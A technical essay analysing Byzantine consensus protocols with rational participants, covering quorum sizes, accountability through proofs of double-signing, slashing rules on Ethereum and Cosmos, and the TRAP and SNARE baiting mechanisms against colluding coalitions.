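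Honest participants can also cause a stall when their machines break down or lose their connection. Saraswat and Nag point out that PBFT stops whenever too few honest members are online to form a quorum. A bigger quorum leaves less room for such failures, though this may matter little in normal times. Avarikioti and colleagues found participation above five-sixths in more than 99% of the blocks they observed on Ethereum and Cosmos. Five-sixths of 101 is about 85 votes, enough for any quorum in the table. These figures are for ordinary operation, and participation could be much lower if somebody were paying validators to stay away.

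Malkhi and colleagues made a similar assumption about motives five years before pRFT, without using payoffs. Their "alive-but-corrupt" participants do anything that helps break safety, and may collude with each other and with Byzantine participants. If they cannot break safety, they help keep the ledger running. The rationale is that an attacker can profit from a fork, for instance by double-spending, whereas halting the ledger usually earns it nothing and may lose it the fees it would have collected.

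Rational participants count as Byzantine in the safety proof and as honest in the proof of progress. The protocol therefore has to prevent forks by the whole coalition, but stalls only by its Byzantine members. With a quorum of three-quarters, it tolerates up to a quarter of the group being Byzantine and up to half being Byzantine or rational.

These are pRFT's limits. Malkhi and colleagues had already attributed the same limits to two protocols, Thunderella and Sync HotStuff, when they run in their fast mode. They also remark that a larger quorum in PBFT gives this kind of tolerance. The limits in pRFT's main result were therefore already known in 2024, and its new claim is that rational participants will choose to follow the protocol.

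An alive-but-corrupt participant attacks whenever it can succeed, whatever the penalty, while a type-1 participant weighs the gain against the deposit. The alive-but-corrupt model is therefore the more cautious of the two for safety. For progress, both models assume the cooperation they need. Srivastava and Gujar build it into the payoff table, and Malkhi and colleagues build it into the definition of the fault. Malkhi and colleagues leave the analysis of incentives open and acknowledge a gap in their proof of progress. If some clients accept blocks on too few votes, corrupt participants can cheat those clients, and the model does not specify whether they would keep voting on blocks for the other clients.

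An attack that fails can still interrupt the ledger. Suppose that 50 members of the group of 101 double-sign, and one of the 26 honest participants on the larger side is offline. Both sides stop at 75 votes, nobody finalises anything, and the round times out. *Orcaella* (2026), a recent protocol that uses the alive-but-corrupt model, accepts such interruptions. If alive-but-corrupt participants attack, its ledger stops making progress until a recovery procedure finishes, but clients who wait for the slower, more cautious of its two confirmation paths remain safe.

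### Letting each client choose

Raising the quorum for everyone exposes all users to a higher risk of a stall. Malkhi and colleagues avoid this by separating two quorums. Participants lock and unlock blocks with one quorum, r, and each client chooses how many votes, c, to wait for before treating a payment as final. Waiting for more votes makes sense for a payment of $1 million, since more participants may be willing to collude over it than over a payment of $5.

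A fork that deceives a client waiting for c votes needs c + r − n deviators, and n − c + 1 silent participants can keep the client waiting. Suppose that r is 68 in the group of 101. A client that waits for 85 votes is safe from forks by any coalition smaller than 52, but 17 silent participants can block its payment. If c and r are both 76, a fork needs 51 deviators, almost as many as before, and it takes 26 silent participants to block the payment.

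The client has to wait for more votes because only one of the two overlapping quorums has grown. Each extra vote it waits for adds one deviator to the number needed for a fork, whereas raising both quorums by one vote adds two. But the other clients can still accept payments after 68 votes. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) uses the same idea and lets each client choose one limit for attacks on safety and another for attacks on progress.

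### Does a third of the group always suffice for a fork?

Srivastava and Gujar's pRFT allows rational and Byzantine validators together to make up almost half of the group. Avarikioti and colleagues appear to contradict this, stating in their abstract that under partial synchrony no quorum-based protocol can work once the two kinds of validator together exceed a third.

The theorem behind this statement, Theorem 3.3, is narrower. It covers protocols that finalise a block if and only if it has q votes, and it concludes that they fail if

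q ≤ k + t + ⌊h/2⌋,

where h is the number of honest participants. The right-hand side is the number of votes that the coalition can collect for each of two conflicting blocks when it splits the honest participants as evenly as possible. The condition is the same as k + t ≥ 2q − n, so it expresses the overlap of two quorums in another way.

For a coalition of 50 in a group of 101, h is 51 and half of that, rounded down, is 25. The theorem therefore rules out every quorum up to 75. pRFT's quorum is 76, so the theorem does not apply to it.

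The one-third figure comes from Corollary 3.4, which applies the theorem to protocols with the usual quorum. With 100 validators, a quorum of 67 is designed to tolerate 33 Byzantine validators, and any coalition of 34 can fork the ledger. If only 10 validators are Byzantine, 24 rational ones who double-sign can complete the coalition, so having fewer Byzantine validators than the protocol allows for does not by itself prevent a fork. The corollary holds only "without enlarging the quorum size", a condition missing from the abstract.

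Avarikioti and colleagues then propose a larger quorum, in which clients wait for n − t votes, where t is the actual number of Byzantine validators. They rely on participation rewards to make rational validators vote. With t = 25 and n = 101, the quorum is 76. pRFT uses the same remedy but fixes the quorum in advance from t0, since nobody knows t. Avarikioti and colleagues also prove, however, that under partial synchrony no quorum works if there are at least half as many Byzantine validators as honest ones.

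Avarikioti and colleagues describe the change as one to the clients' quorum, but Malkhi and colleagues' formula implies that this is not enough. If clients wait for 76 votes while validators still lock and unlock with 68, a fork needs only 76 + 68 − 101 = 43 deviators. A coalition of that size can get a block finalised in one round, deny holding a lock in the next, and persuade the honest validators to finalise a different block. To protect the ledger from 50 deviators, validators must use the larger quorum too, as they do in pRFT.

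### What depends on motives

Theorem 3.3 depends on more than the number of votes, because a coalition that can fork a ledger may not profit from doing so. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore assume no limits on the coins that rational validators can spend, the bribes they can get from dishonest clients, or the participation rewards they can collect. They also assume that clients accept a block based on its votes, without asking other participants whether a rival block exists.

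Under these assumptions, for any deposit D, there is a case in which a rational validator spends more than q × D coins, the total deposits of a quorum, on each side of the fork. The fork would then pay better than reporting the fraud, even if the protocol confiscated all those deposits and offered them to anyone who reported it. If the amount at stake has a limit, a deposit may deter a coalition large enough to fork the ledger. A coalition smaller than 2q − n cannot fork it even with unlimited funds.

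Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh prove in Theorem 9 that if 101 participants finalise blocks with a quorum of 81, and at most 60 of them deviate, no two honest participants can finalise different blocks. Any two quorums share at least 2 × 81 − 101 = 61 participants, so at least one participant in both is honest. The proof assumes nothing about payoffs, so it also covers participants who want to stop the ledger altogether.

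Their Theorem 10 states that honest play is then (k, t)-robust without any deposit, provided that at most 20 of the 60 participants are Byzantine. This result depends on the payoffs. A rational participant gets 1 if the group agrees on a valid block and 0 if it does not, and can earn more than 1 only from a fork. Theorem 9 rules out forks, so no deviation can yield more than the 1 that honest play already earns. If a competitor paid some of the rational participants to keep the ledger from deciding anything, Theorem 10 would fail but Theorem 9 would still hold.

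The same division applies to pRFT. Within its limits, a coalition could not complete a fork even if deposits were zero. With a deposit, a participant that double-signs may lose money despite having had no chance of success. A protocol that must withstand more than 2q − n participants who might cheat has to rely on the deposit to deter enough of them from double-signing, which works only if the protocol can prove who double-signed.

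## Proof of double-signing and the deposit at risk

When the leader and two allies forked the seven firms' ledger, firm A held five signed commits for block X, and firm C held five for block Y. Each set is a quorum certificate, meaning a set of matching signed votes large enough for a decision. Anyone who holds both certificates can identify the firms that cheated by signing commits for both blocks.

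### From two signatures to a proof

After C sends its certificate to A, A looks for names that appear on both certificates and finds the leader and its two allies. For each of the three, A checks that both signatures match the firm's public key, that both messages belong to the same step of the same round at the same block height, and that the two blocks conflict. If all of this holds, the pair of signatures is a proof of fraud.

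Anybody can repeat these checks with public information. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *BFT Protocol Forensics* that such a proof convinces outsiders without any assumption about how many participants are honest. The ledger can also run the checks. Under the standard rule that Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) describe in *Too Late to Slash*, somebody submits the two signatures in a transaction. If they are valid and conflict, the ledger sets the validator's stake to zero and records the offence so that nobody can reuse the evidence.

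To frame firm D, someone would need D's signature on two blocks for the same step. D signs only one, and nobody can forge the other or pass off an old vote as a new one. Chung and Liu-Zhang call the general property honest-stake safety, which means that no coalition, however large, can produce acceptable evidence against a validator that follows the protocol.

This protects validators that follow the protocol, but not those that break it by mistake. A firm that runs a backup copy of its voting software with the same key may accidentally sign two conflicting blocks, and the proof against it is as valid as if it had signed them deliberately.

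The certificates must also record who signed. Some protocols compress the votes into a threshold signature, a short signature that proves enough participants signed but not which ones. Sheng and colleagues instead assume a combined signature with a list of the signers, which may make the messages longer.

### Accountability, and forks that span two rounds

Under Srivastava and Gujar's definition of accountability, if two honest participants output different decisions, all honest participants eventually obtain a proof of fraud, and a public procedure can extract at least t0 + 1 culprits from it. For the seven firms, t0 + 1 is three, which is the minimum overlap of two quorums of five. In a group of 101 that uses pRFT's quorum of 76, the definition requires 26 culprits, but any two certificates for the same step share at least 51 signers.

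The idea goes back to *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), which adds a layer of votes to an existing blockchain. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two-thirds of the stake vote for a link to it from a justified source. It becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the stake also vote for a link from it to the next checkpoint.

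Casper forbids a validator from casting two votes with the same target height, or a vote that surrounds another of its votes by starting earlier and ending later.

Suppose the checkpoint at height 3 is final because two-thirds of the stake voted for the link from 3 to 4, and a conflicting checkpoint later becomes final at height 6. If the rival branch has a justified checkpoint at height 3 or 4, at least a third of the stake has voted for two different checkpoints at the same height. If it has none, one of its links must jump over both heights, for example from 2 to 5. Two-thirds voted for that link and two-thirds for the link from 3 to 4, so at least a third voted for both, and the longer link surrounds the shorter one. Either way, validators with at least a third of the stake have broken a rule, and their signed votes prove it. According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes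 Ethereum's protocol, researchers have also checked Casper's proof in the proof assistant Coq.

Surrounding votes are not double-signing in the narrow sense, because the two votes belong to different steps. Under PBFT's next leader, a coalition can also replace a final block by falsely denying that its members hold a lock, and this is not double-signing in the narrow sense either, for the same reason. Suppose A, B and the three cheats commit to X in one round, and A finalises it. In the next round, C and D truthfully declare that they hold no lock on X, and the three cheats falsely declare the same. A dishonest leader can use these five statements to persuade everybody, including A and B, to vote for Y, and C finalises Y.

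A and B have now signed votes for both X and Y without doing anything wrong, so a rule against voting for different blocks in different rounds would wrongly punish them. The evidence of cheating is a commit to X together with a later denial of the lock, and only the three cheats have signed both.

*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2019) presented the first accountable consensus algorithm for partially synchronous networks. The algorithm guarantees consensus when fewer than a third of participants are malicious. If malicious participants cause a fork, it eventually exposes at least a third of the group. Civit and colleagues proved that detecting double-signing within a round is not enough for accountability, and that participants need extra records covering a number of rounds that grows with the size of the group. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee detection within a fixed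 time, which leaves open whether a cheat can withdraw its deposit before the proof arrives.

### Which protocols expose the culprits

Sheng and colleagues asked how many culprits an investigator can identify after an existing protocol forks, given the records of some honest participants. The answer depends on details that don't affect a protocol's safety or speed. In PBFT with signatures, one honest participant's copy of the new leader's message is enough to identify culprits, because that message contains the false statements about locks.

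One version of PBFT replaces the signatures on votes with message authentication codes, which are tags computed from a secret that the sender and receiver share. The receiver can use a tag to verify who sent a vote, but could also have computed the tag, so it isn't proof to a third party. After a fork in this version, an investigator cannot prove anyone guilty, even with every honest participant's records.

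In HotStuff, a later protocol that sends fewer messages, the new leader passes on only the most recent certificate it knows, without any statements about locks. A participant that committed to X and then votes for Y based on an older certificate has broken the rules, but an investigator has to prove that the certificate was older. This is easy if the vote states the certificate's round number. Otherwise, the voter can claim that it relied on a newer certificate and refuse to produce it.

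| Protocol (n = 3t0 + 1) | Culprits an investigator can prove | Honest participants' records needed |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | t0 + 1 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes state the certificate's round | t0 + 1 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes contain a hash (short fingerprint) of the certificate | t0 + 1 | t0 + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes contain neither | 1 | All |
| PBFT with authentication codes | 0 | All are not enough |
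| Algorand | 0 | All are not enough |

This explains why *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) lists PBFT and HotStuff among the accountable protocols, while Srivastava and Gujar's comparison marks both as not accountable. Each is right about some version of the protocols. Definitions of accountability also differ. Civit and colleagues require the two participants that disagree to find the culprits themselves, whereas Sheng and colleagues let an investigator collect records from others.

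The positive results hold only if at most 2t0 participants are Byzantine. If five of the seven firms cheat, they form a quorum by themselves, so they can hold the incriminating round in private, and no honest firm receives the message that would convict them. The problem is worse in protocols for synchronous networks that tolerate almost half the group. Sheng and colleagues proved that with n = 2t0 + 1, an investigator can never be sure of proving more than one participant guilty. With seven firms and a quorum of four, for example, two quorums may share only one member.

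Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *As easy as ABC*, add accountability to existing protocols with a final exchange of messages, so designers no longer need a special protocol. Each participant signs the value it has decided and outputs it only after collecting a certificate of n − t0 matching signatures. An honest participant signs only one decision, even if cheating participants have misled it. If two participants output conflicting values, their certificates therefore come from the same step, and anyone who signed both is guilty, however many rounds the fork took. Civit, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, present a newer general method of this kind.

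But *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) proves that no accountable protocol can, like Bitcoin, keep running however many participants go offline. Suppose each half of the group extends the ledger on the assumption that the other half is offline. The two ledgers conflict, yet each participant has signed only what an honest one would have signed if the other half had really been offline. Neu and colleagues suggest keeping two ledgers, a fast one that always grows and an accountable one that follows behind it.

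### Why a fork in PoS-HotStuff exposes a third of the stake

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) gives a short proof of accountability for PoS-HotStuff, a version of HotStuff that weights votes by stake. Validators vote on a block in three stages. A certificate for any stage needs votes from more than two-thirds of the stake, and each new block includes a stage 1 certificate for its parent. A validator locks when it sees a stage 2 certificate and casts its stage 3 vote. From then on, it must refuse any block whose included certificate comes from a round earlier than the one in which it locked.

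A validator is guilty if it has signed both of these votes:

- a stage 3 vote for a block B in some round v;
- a stage 1 vote, in round v or later, for a different block B′ whose included certificate dates from before round v.

An honest validator never signs such a pair, because it votes for only one block in round v and its lock makes it refuse B′ in later rounds.

Suppose the ledger forks, so that two incompatible blocks both have certificates for all three stages. Let B be the one from the earlier round, v, and let B′ be the earliest block that is incompatible with B and received a stage 1 certificate in round v or later. The certificate inside B′ must date from before round v. Otherwise, the parent of B′ would be either an earlier incompatible block, which contradicts the choice of B′, or B or one of its descendants, which would make B′ compatible with B.

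If validators have staked 900 coins in total, those who cast stage 3 votes for B hold more than 600, and so do those who cast stage 1 votes for B′. The validators in both groups must together hold more than 300 coins, and each of them has signed a guilty pair. Anyone with the two certificates can list these validators.

### When the deposit is large enough

A proof of fraud deters a rational participant only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Let p be the chance that somebody finds the proof and the ledger carries out the penalty, L the deposit and G the gain from a fork. A validator with enough votes to fork the ledger alone will not do so if

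p × L > G.

With a deposit of 32 coins and a gain of 20, p must be above 62.5% for the attack to lose money on average. If p is 90%, the validator's expected loss from its deposit is 28.8 coins, so the attack costs it 8.8 coins on average. If p is 50%, the expected loss is 16 coins, so the attack earns it 4.

If k rational participants share the gain equally, each compares the expected loss with G/k, and the condition becomes

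p × L > G/k, or G < k × p × L.

In the group of 101 with a quorum of 68, a fork requires 35 double-signers. If all of them are rational, deposits of 32 coins and a p of 90% deter any fork worth less than 35 × 28.8 = 1,008 coins to them. But if 33 of them are Byzantine and want neither a share nor their deposits back, the two rational participants split the whole gain, and the limit falls to 2 × 28.8 = 57.6 coins. Adding up the deposits of everyone who would have to double-sign therefore overstates the protection when some of them are Byzantine.

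A large coalition also puts fewer deposits at risk than it has members. If 50 rational participants fork the same ledger, 35 of them have to sign both blocks, while the other 15 can sign one each and leave no proof of a violation. Suppose the gain is 1,400 coins. An equal share is 28 coins, less than the expected loss of 28.8, so under the formula with k = 50, nobody should join. But the whole coalition expects to lose only 1,008 coins, and the 15 can compensate the 35 and still leave everybody better off. If members can pay each other, the formula should use the number of double-signers that a fork requires instead of k.

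No fixed deposit satisfies the condition if there is no limit on how much the cheats can spend twice. All 101 deposits total 3,232 coins, but nothing prevents a coalition from buying goods for 10,000 coins on each side of a fork. If 35 participants split the gain, each gets about 286 coins, ten times the expected loss. Deposits of 320 coins would just cover this case, but they would be too small for a payment of 20,000 coins. CoBRA therefore caps the value at risk.

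Chung and Liu-Zhang cite roughly $100 billion of stake on Ethereum and a claim that activity worth tens of billions depends on it. A third of the stake is about $33 billion. The amounts are similar, so it is unclear whether the condition holds even if every double-signer is rational and certain to be punished. Chung and Liu-Zhang dispute that punishment is certain, since a coalition may be able to keep the penalty out of the ledger.

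### Slashing on Ethereum and Cosmos

Ethereum slashes validators for proposing two different blocks for the same slot (one proposer's 12-second turn), for casting two conflicting votes with the same target, and for casting a vote that surrounds another. It deducts the first part of the penalty as soon as the ledger accepts the proof. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* gives this deduction as 1/32 of the validator's balance, but Ethereum's Pectra upgrade of May 2025 cut it to 1/4,096. The upgrade also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. A validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH at once under the old rule but loses 0.5 ETH under the new one, and a validator with 32 ETH now loses less than 0.01 ETH.

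The slashed validator then waits about 36 days before it can leave, and loses about 0.07 ETH if it performs no duties in that time. Around halfway through, Ethereum applies a correlation penalty, which depends on how many others committed offences in the same period. eth2book's *Part 2* gives the formula

min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's balance, S the total balance slashed in the period and T the total stake. If offenders hold 1% of the stake, each loses 3% of its balance. If they hold 10%, each loses 30%, and if they hold a third, each loses everything.

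This matches the theory well, since a fork must expose at least a third of the stake. It also means that L is not constant, because a validator that double-signs alone loses almost nothing. Nearly all of the deterrent depends on others being caught as well.

Each Cosmos chain sets its own penalty for double-signing. On the Cosmos Hub, the penalty is usually a flat 5% of the validator's stake and permanent exclusion from voting. Withdrawals there usually take 21 days, which leaves time to submit evidence. If validators with a third of the stake fork a chain with this penalty, they lose about 1.7% of the total stake, compared with a third under Ethereum's formula, so the gain that the penalty can deter is twenty times smaller. Exclusion adds to the deterrent because the validator also loses its future income. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* gives a range of penalties from 0.01% to 100%, depending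 on severity.

Small penalties for isolated offences make sense if most offenders are careless, and the record suggests that many are. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for block proposals. In about 81% of cases, the slashing came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. The total had reached 525 by September 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*.

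One of the largest slashing incidents happened on 10 September 2025. Unlock Blockchain reported that Ethereum slashed 39 validators that day because of mistakes by two staking companies. Ankr triggered penalties during routine maintenance, and Allnodes accidentally created duplicate validators while moving its systems. The reported loss of about 0.3 ETH per validator may be rough, because it is more than the rules imply for a validator with 32 ETH.

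This episode accounts for about 7% of all slashings up to then. The exact share caused by operator error is hard to establish, because two signatures from a duplicated machine look the same as two from an attacker, and the cause is known only if the operator explains it. Chung and Liu-Zhang call such errors a common cause of slashing. The record is weak evidence that deposits deter coalitions, because its cases are small, far below the third of the stake that a fork would need.

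Errors also limit how severe a penalty can sensibly be. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) notes that slashing puts honest validators at risk too, so harsher rules may discourage people from becoming validators and leave the ledger less secure. The Avalanche blockchain reduces the rewards of validators that are often offline.

### What leaves no proof

Every proof in this section consists of signed messages that no honest participant would have signed together. A participant that sends nothing, or leaves a payment out of its block, produces no such messages. *STAKESURE* (2024), which analyses slashing as a defence against bribery, states that no protocol can attribute liveness failures to particular validators.

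Civit, Gilbert and colleagues observe in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* that a protocol in a synchronous network can require signed messages at set times and expose anyone who fails to respond. *Vigil* (2026) aims to hold participants accountable for selective silence. Under partial synchrony, however, silence still carries no penalty.

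## Rewards for betraying a coalition

A deposit deters a fork only if the ledger can still collect it afterwards, and by then the cheaters may have spent their coins and left. In *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022) proposed stopping the fork earlier by paying a member of the coalition to submit the proof of fraud before any conflicting decision becomes final. In this strategy, which they call baiting, a rational participant double-signs with the others, collects the evidence against them and turns them in.

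### From predecision to decision

In TRAP, every participant first locks up a deposit L. The group then runs an accountable protocol such as Polygraph, but treats the output only as a predecision. Betrayals happen in a further phase that turns the predecision into a decision.

Take the seven firms with a quorum of five, of which one is Byzantine and two, P and Q, are rational. Suppose these three have double-signed, so that A and B have predecided block X while C and D have predecided block Y. The final phase then has four steps:

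1. Each firm broadcasts an encrypted commitment, which contains either a fingerprint of its predecision or a set of proofs of fraud.
2. Each firm broadcasts a list of the first five commitments it received.
3. After receiving five such lists, a firm broadcasts the key to its own commitment.
4. If five opened commitments match, that predecision becomes final. If a commitment instead contains valid proofs against at least three firms, the remaining firms draw a winner at random from the betrayers. The winner gets a reward R, and every other proven cheat loses its deposit. The honest firms then choose X or Y by a fixed rule, or merge the two blocks.

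A and B need all three cheaters to reach five commitments for X, and C and D need them for Y. If P withholds its commitments, each half has only four. P receives a quorum certificate for X from one half and one for Y from the other, which together prove who double-signed. P commits to this evidence, waits until enough firms have listed its commitment, and then reveals the key.

The encryption protects P's reward. If P sent its proof unencrypted, the Byzantine firm could copy it and claim to be a betrayer too, and this threat might keep P loyal. TRAP accepts a betrayer only if its commitment appears on at least t0 + 1 lists, and by the time P reveals its key, a member that has not yet committed can no longer get onto that many. Each commitment holds either a vote or a proof, so a member that keeps a proof in reserve withholds its vote from the fork. *STAKE* (2026) describes a newer protocol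 that also encrypts the proof and pays betrayers out of the attackers' penalties.

### What a betrayal has to pay

TRAP sets the reward at R = t0 × L. A betrayal exposes at least t0 + 1 participants, so the deposits of the exposed participants who do not win the reward cover it, and honest participants pay nothing. A coalition of only rational participants cannot profit by staging a fork and betraying itself, because its members together lose at least as much as the winner collects.

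Let m be the number of betrayers it takes to stop the fork. If exactly m members betray, each wins with probability 1/m and otherwise loses its deposit, so each can expect

R/m − L(m − 1)/m = L(t0 − m + 1)/m.

Staying loyal pays G/k, where G is the total gain from the fork and the k rational members split all of it. Betrayal therefore pays more if

L > G × m / (k(t0 − m + 1)).

For the seven firms, m is 1 and the gain is 10 coins, so the deposit must be above 10/(2 × 2) = 2.5 coins. With a deposit of 3 coins, the reward is 6, and P does better by betraying whether or not Q stays loyal. If Q stays loyal, P gets 6 coins by betraying and 5 by going along with the fork. If Q betrays too, P expects 1.5 coins from betraying and loses 3 by staying loyal.

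Honest play, however, is not P's best strategy. If P expects Q and the Byzantine firm to double-sign, it earns nothing by following the protocol from the start and 6 coins by joining them and then reporting them. The ledger stays safe when P does this.

A designer does not know how many participants are rational or Byzantine, so the deposit L has to cover the worst mix TRAP allows. In that mix, a single rational participant has t0 Byzantine partners who would let it keep the whole gain G, so L must exceed G/t0. For 101 validators, with t0 = 33 and blocks worth up to $10 million, the deposit must exceed about $303,000.

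TRAP's guarantee also requires n > 2(k + t) and n > 1.5k + 3t. These conditions are meant to ensure that the betrayers get onto enough lists and that latecomers do not. In a group of 101, a coalition can then have at most 50 members, and a coalition of 50 can include at most 17 Byzantine members. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli illustrate their result with a coalition of one rational and two Byzantine participants in a group of seven, but this doesn't meet the second condition, because 1.5 + 6 is 7.5. Two rational participants and one Byzantine, as in the example of the seven firms, would satisfy both conditions.

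### Why baiting is said to be necessary

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also argue that any protocol of this kind needs baiting. They require the protocol to withstand t0 Byzantine participants, just under a third of the group, and some coalitions of at least a third. The first requirement limits the quorum to n − t0, which lets a large enough coalition fork the ledger. If a fork pays rational members more than agreement does, they will fork unless at least m of them have a reason to break away, and a strategy that gives them one is by definition a baiting strategy.

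The definition leaves open whether the reason to betray must be a reward or whether the fear of losing a deposit is enough. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, whose work-in-progress SNARE protocol adapts TRAP to a larger quorum, prove that punishment alone fails if there is a limit on what a member can lose but none on what a fork can earn. For example, if 33 rational members can lose $310,000 each, a fork worth more than $10.23 million is profitable despite the punishment.

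A designer can therefore avoid the argument's conclusion either by limiting the gain, as CoBRA does, or by choosing a quorum so large that the coalition cannot fork the ledger. Srivastava and Gujar chose the larger quorum for pRFT, so it tolerates fewer Byzantine participants.

### One betrayer changes nothing

The seven firms are a special case because one betrayer is enough. In general, the number of betrayers must satisfy

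m > t0 + (k + t − n)/2.

With n = 101, t0 = 33 and a coalition of 50, the right-hand side is 7.5, so eight members must betray to prevent two quorums. The 51 honest participants can split into groups of 26 and 25, and the quorum is 68. If seven members betray, the other 43 can still bring both groups to a quorum. If eight betray, the remaining 42 can bring the smaller group to only 67 votes.

Suppose that 33 members of this coalition are rational and 17 are Byzantine, that the fork is worth $10 million, and that the deposit is $310,000, slightly above TRAP's minimum. The reward is then $10.23 million. The following table gives a rational member's expected payoffs if a betrayer who fails to stop the fork gets nothing:

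| Other members who betray | Staying loyal | Betraying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | $303,000 | 0 |
| 7 | $303,000 | $1,007,500 |
| 8 | −$310,000 | $861,000 |
| 32 | −$310,000 | $9,400 |

A player gains by betraying the coalition only if at least seven others also betray it. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli acknowledge that the first m − 1 betrayers do not prevent the fork, but they still write that baiting strictly dominates going along with the fork. Their proof covers only the case where m − 1 others betray, which does not meet even their own definition of strict dominance. It shows that betraying is a best reply when enough others betray, which is a Nash-type guarantee.

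### The second equilibrium

Srivastava and Gujar build their main objection to TRAP, Theorem 3 of their paper, on this gap. The argument runs as follows:

1. The rational members of the coalition split the gain from a fork equally. A member who betrays gets nothing if the fork succeeds anyway.
2. If the coalition is large enough, it takes at least two betrayers to stop the fork.
3. A member who expects everyone else to stay loyal therefore gets G/k by staying loyal and nothing by betraying, so joint forking is a Nash equilibrium.
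4. The members can sustain this equilibrium over many rounds by ending all cooperation after any betrayal, which game theorists call a grim trigger.
5. Forking pays them more than the equilibrium in which the ledger is safe, so they are more likely to end up there.

The first three steps follow from the table. Srivastava and Gujar require k + t to be greater than t0 + 2, a bound that is exact when n = 3t0 + 1. In a group of 101, n = 3t0 + 2 and the coalition needs one more member, so the objection applies to coalitions of 37 or more. Coalitions of 35 or 36 can fork the ledger, but a single betrayer can stop them.

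The result also undermines TRAP's claim to be (k, t)-robust. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli use a weak version of this standard, under which a protocol fails only if some coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its rational members. In the example, all 33 rational members gain $303,000 each by forking the ledger with the 17 Byzantine ones, so TRAP fails even the weak version. The claim holds only if at least eight members break away, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

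The payoffs in the first step are more open to question. Srivastava and Gujar write that a participant loses its deposit when a proof of fraud contains its conflicting signatures, yet they subtract no deposit after a successful fork. They take this assumption from TRAP, where a cheater can no longer be punished once the fork is final. If the ledger could still collect the deposit, each member of the coalition of 50 would gain $303,000 from the fork but lose $310,000, so the second equilibrium would disappear.

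Late punishment weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the objection would still apply to other coalitions that TRAP allows. In a coalition of 20 rational and 23 Byzantine members, for example, each rational member would receive a $500,000 share from a fork and be $190,000 ahead even after losing the deposit. Stopping this coalition takes five betrayers.

### Which equilibrium is more likely

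Srivastava and Gujar are right that forking pays the coalition more than betrayal does. If all 33 rational members betray the coalition, each can expect only about $9,400. Together they gain just one deposit, $310,000, however many of them betray successfully, because their own deposits fund most of the reward. A fork would bring them $10 million.

But joint forking is vulnerable to smaller groups. If eight members secretly agree to betray the rest, each can expect about $1 million, more than three times its share of the fork. None of the eight would want to back out, because the fork would then succeed and pay that member far less, even if the other seven got no share. The coalition cannot prevent this by dividing the proceeds differently. Any eight members could earn $8.06 million together by betraying it, and offering every group of eight that much would take more than $33 million.

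A member acting alone has to guess what the others will do. If it believes that either nobody else will betray or exactly eight others will, betrayal is the better choice when the chance of eight others betraying is above about 21%. The encrypted commitments make the guess harder, because loyal members cannot see a betrayal in time to react, and betrayers cannot see whether there are enough of them.

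Theorem 3 shows that TRAP may fail, but not that failure is the more likely outcome. Schelling's focal points cannot settle this, because they depend on what the members expect of each other, and the theorem does not model how a coalition forms. Research on accountability does not settle it either, because, as Chung and Liu-Zhang observe, such work assumes a Byzantine adversary and so does not address whether a coalition would form.

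### What repetition adds

The grim trigger matters less than Srivastava and Gujar's proof sketch in the main text suggests. The full proof in the appendix considers a single member deviating in a single round and doesn't use the trigger. When it takes several betrayers to stop a fork, a lone betrayer earns nothing in that round, so the coalition doesn't need to threaten future punishment.

The threat matters when one betrayer is enough. In a coalition of 36 with 18 rational members and the same $310,000 deposit, a betrayer collects $10.23 million once, while a loyal member gets about $556,000 from each fork. If the coalition could fork the ledger in every round, a loyal member would earn more than a betrayer once the discount factor per round was above about 0.95. Blockchain rounds take seconds, so the actual discount factor would be much closer to 1.

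A coalition can hardly fork the ledger every round, though. The first fork exposes at least 35 double-signers as soon as the two halves compare records. If the honest participants exclude them, a coalition of 36 has one member left. A coalition of 50 has 15 left in a group of 66, too few for another fork under the usual quorum. Users would probably also stop accepting the coins. Srivastava and Gujar's model omits both effects, since the same players return in every round and a fork is always worth the same.

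Repetition is a more realistic concern while the network still separates the two halves, because the coalition can fork several blocks in a row before anyone notices. Its total gain may be several times the value of one block, which would make TRAP's deposit too small. The cap that Avarikioti and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it covers a whole time window.

### SNARE

In a group of 101, SNARE needs no deposits to protect against up to 60 cheating members, because it uses a quorum of 81 and an extra round of votes. The extra round adds one message delay and can run while the next block is under way. For more than 60 cheating members, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh bring back TRAP's deposits, encrypted commitments and rewards, which extends the protection to 74 members, or about 73% of the group.

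The limit comes from the procedure for choosing who gets the reward. An attempted fork exposes at least 61 double-signers, which leaves 40 participants to make that choice. Ordinary consensus among 40 participants tolerates at most 13 cheaters, so the limit is 61 + 13 = 74.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh also find that both of TRAP's conditions on n, k and t are unnecessary. A coalition must deliver its members' commitments to both halves of the honest participants to reach a quorum on each side. Because the commitments are encrypted, it cannot filter out the betrayers' commitments. If the protocol counts only lists from participants with no proof of fraud against them, latecomers cannot get onto enough of those lists by deception. For the original TRAP, this raises the limit on coalition size from just under half to just under five-ninths of the group, or from 50 to 56 members out of 101. But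 a coalition of 52 or more can fork the ledger three ways, so the deposit has to cover twice the gain.

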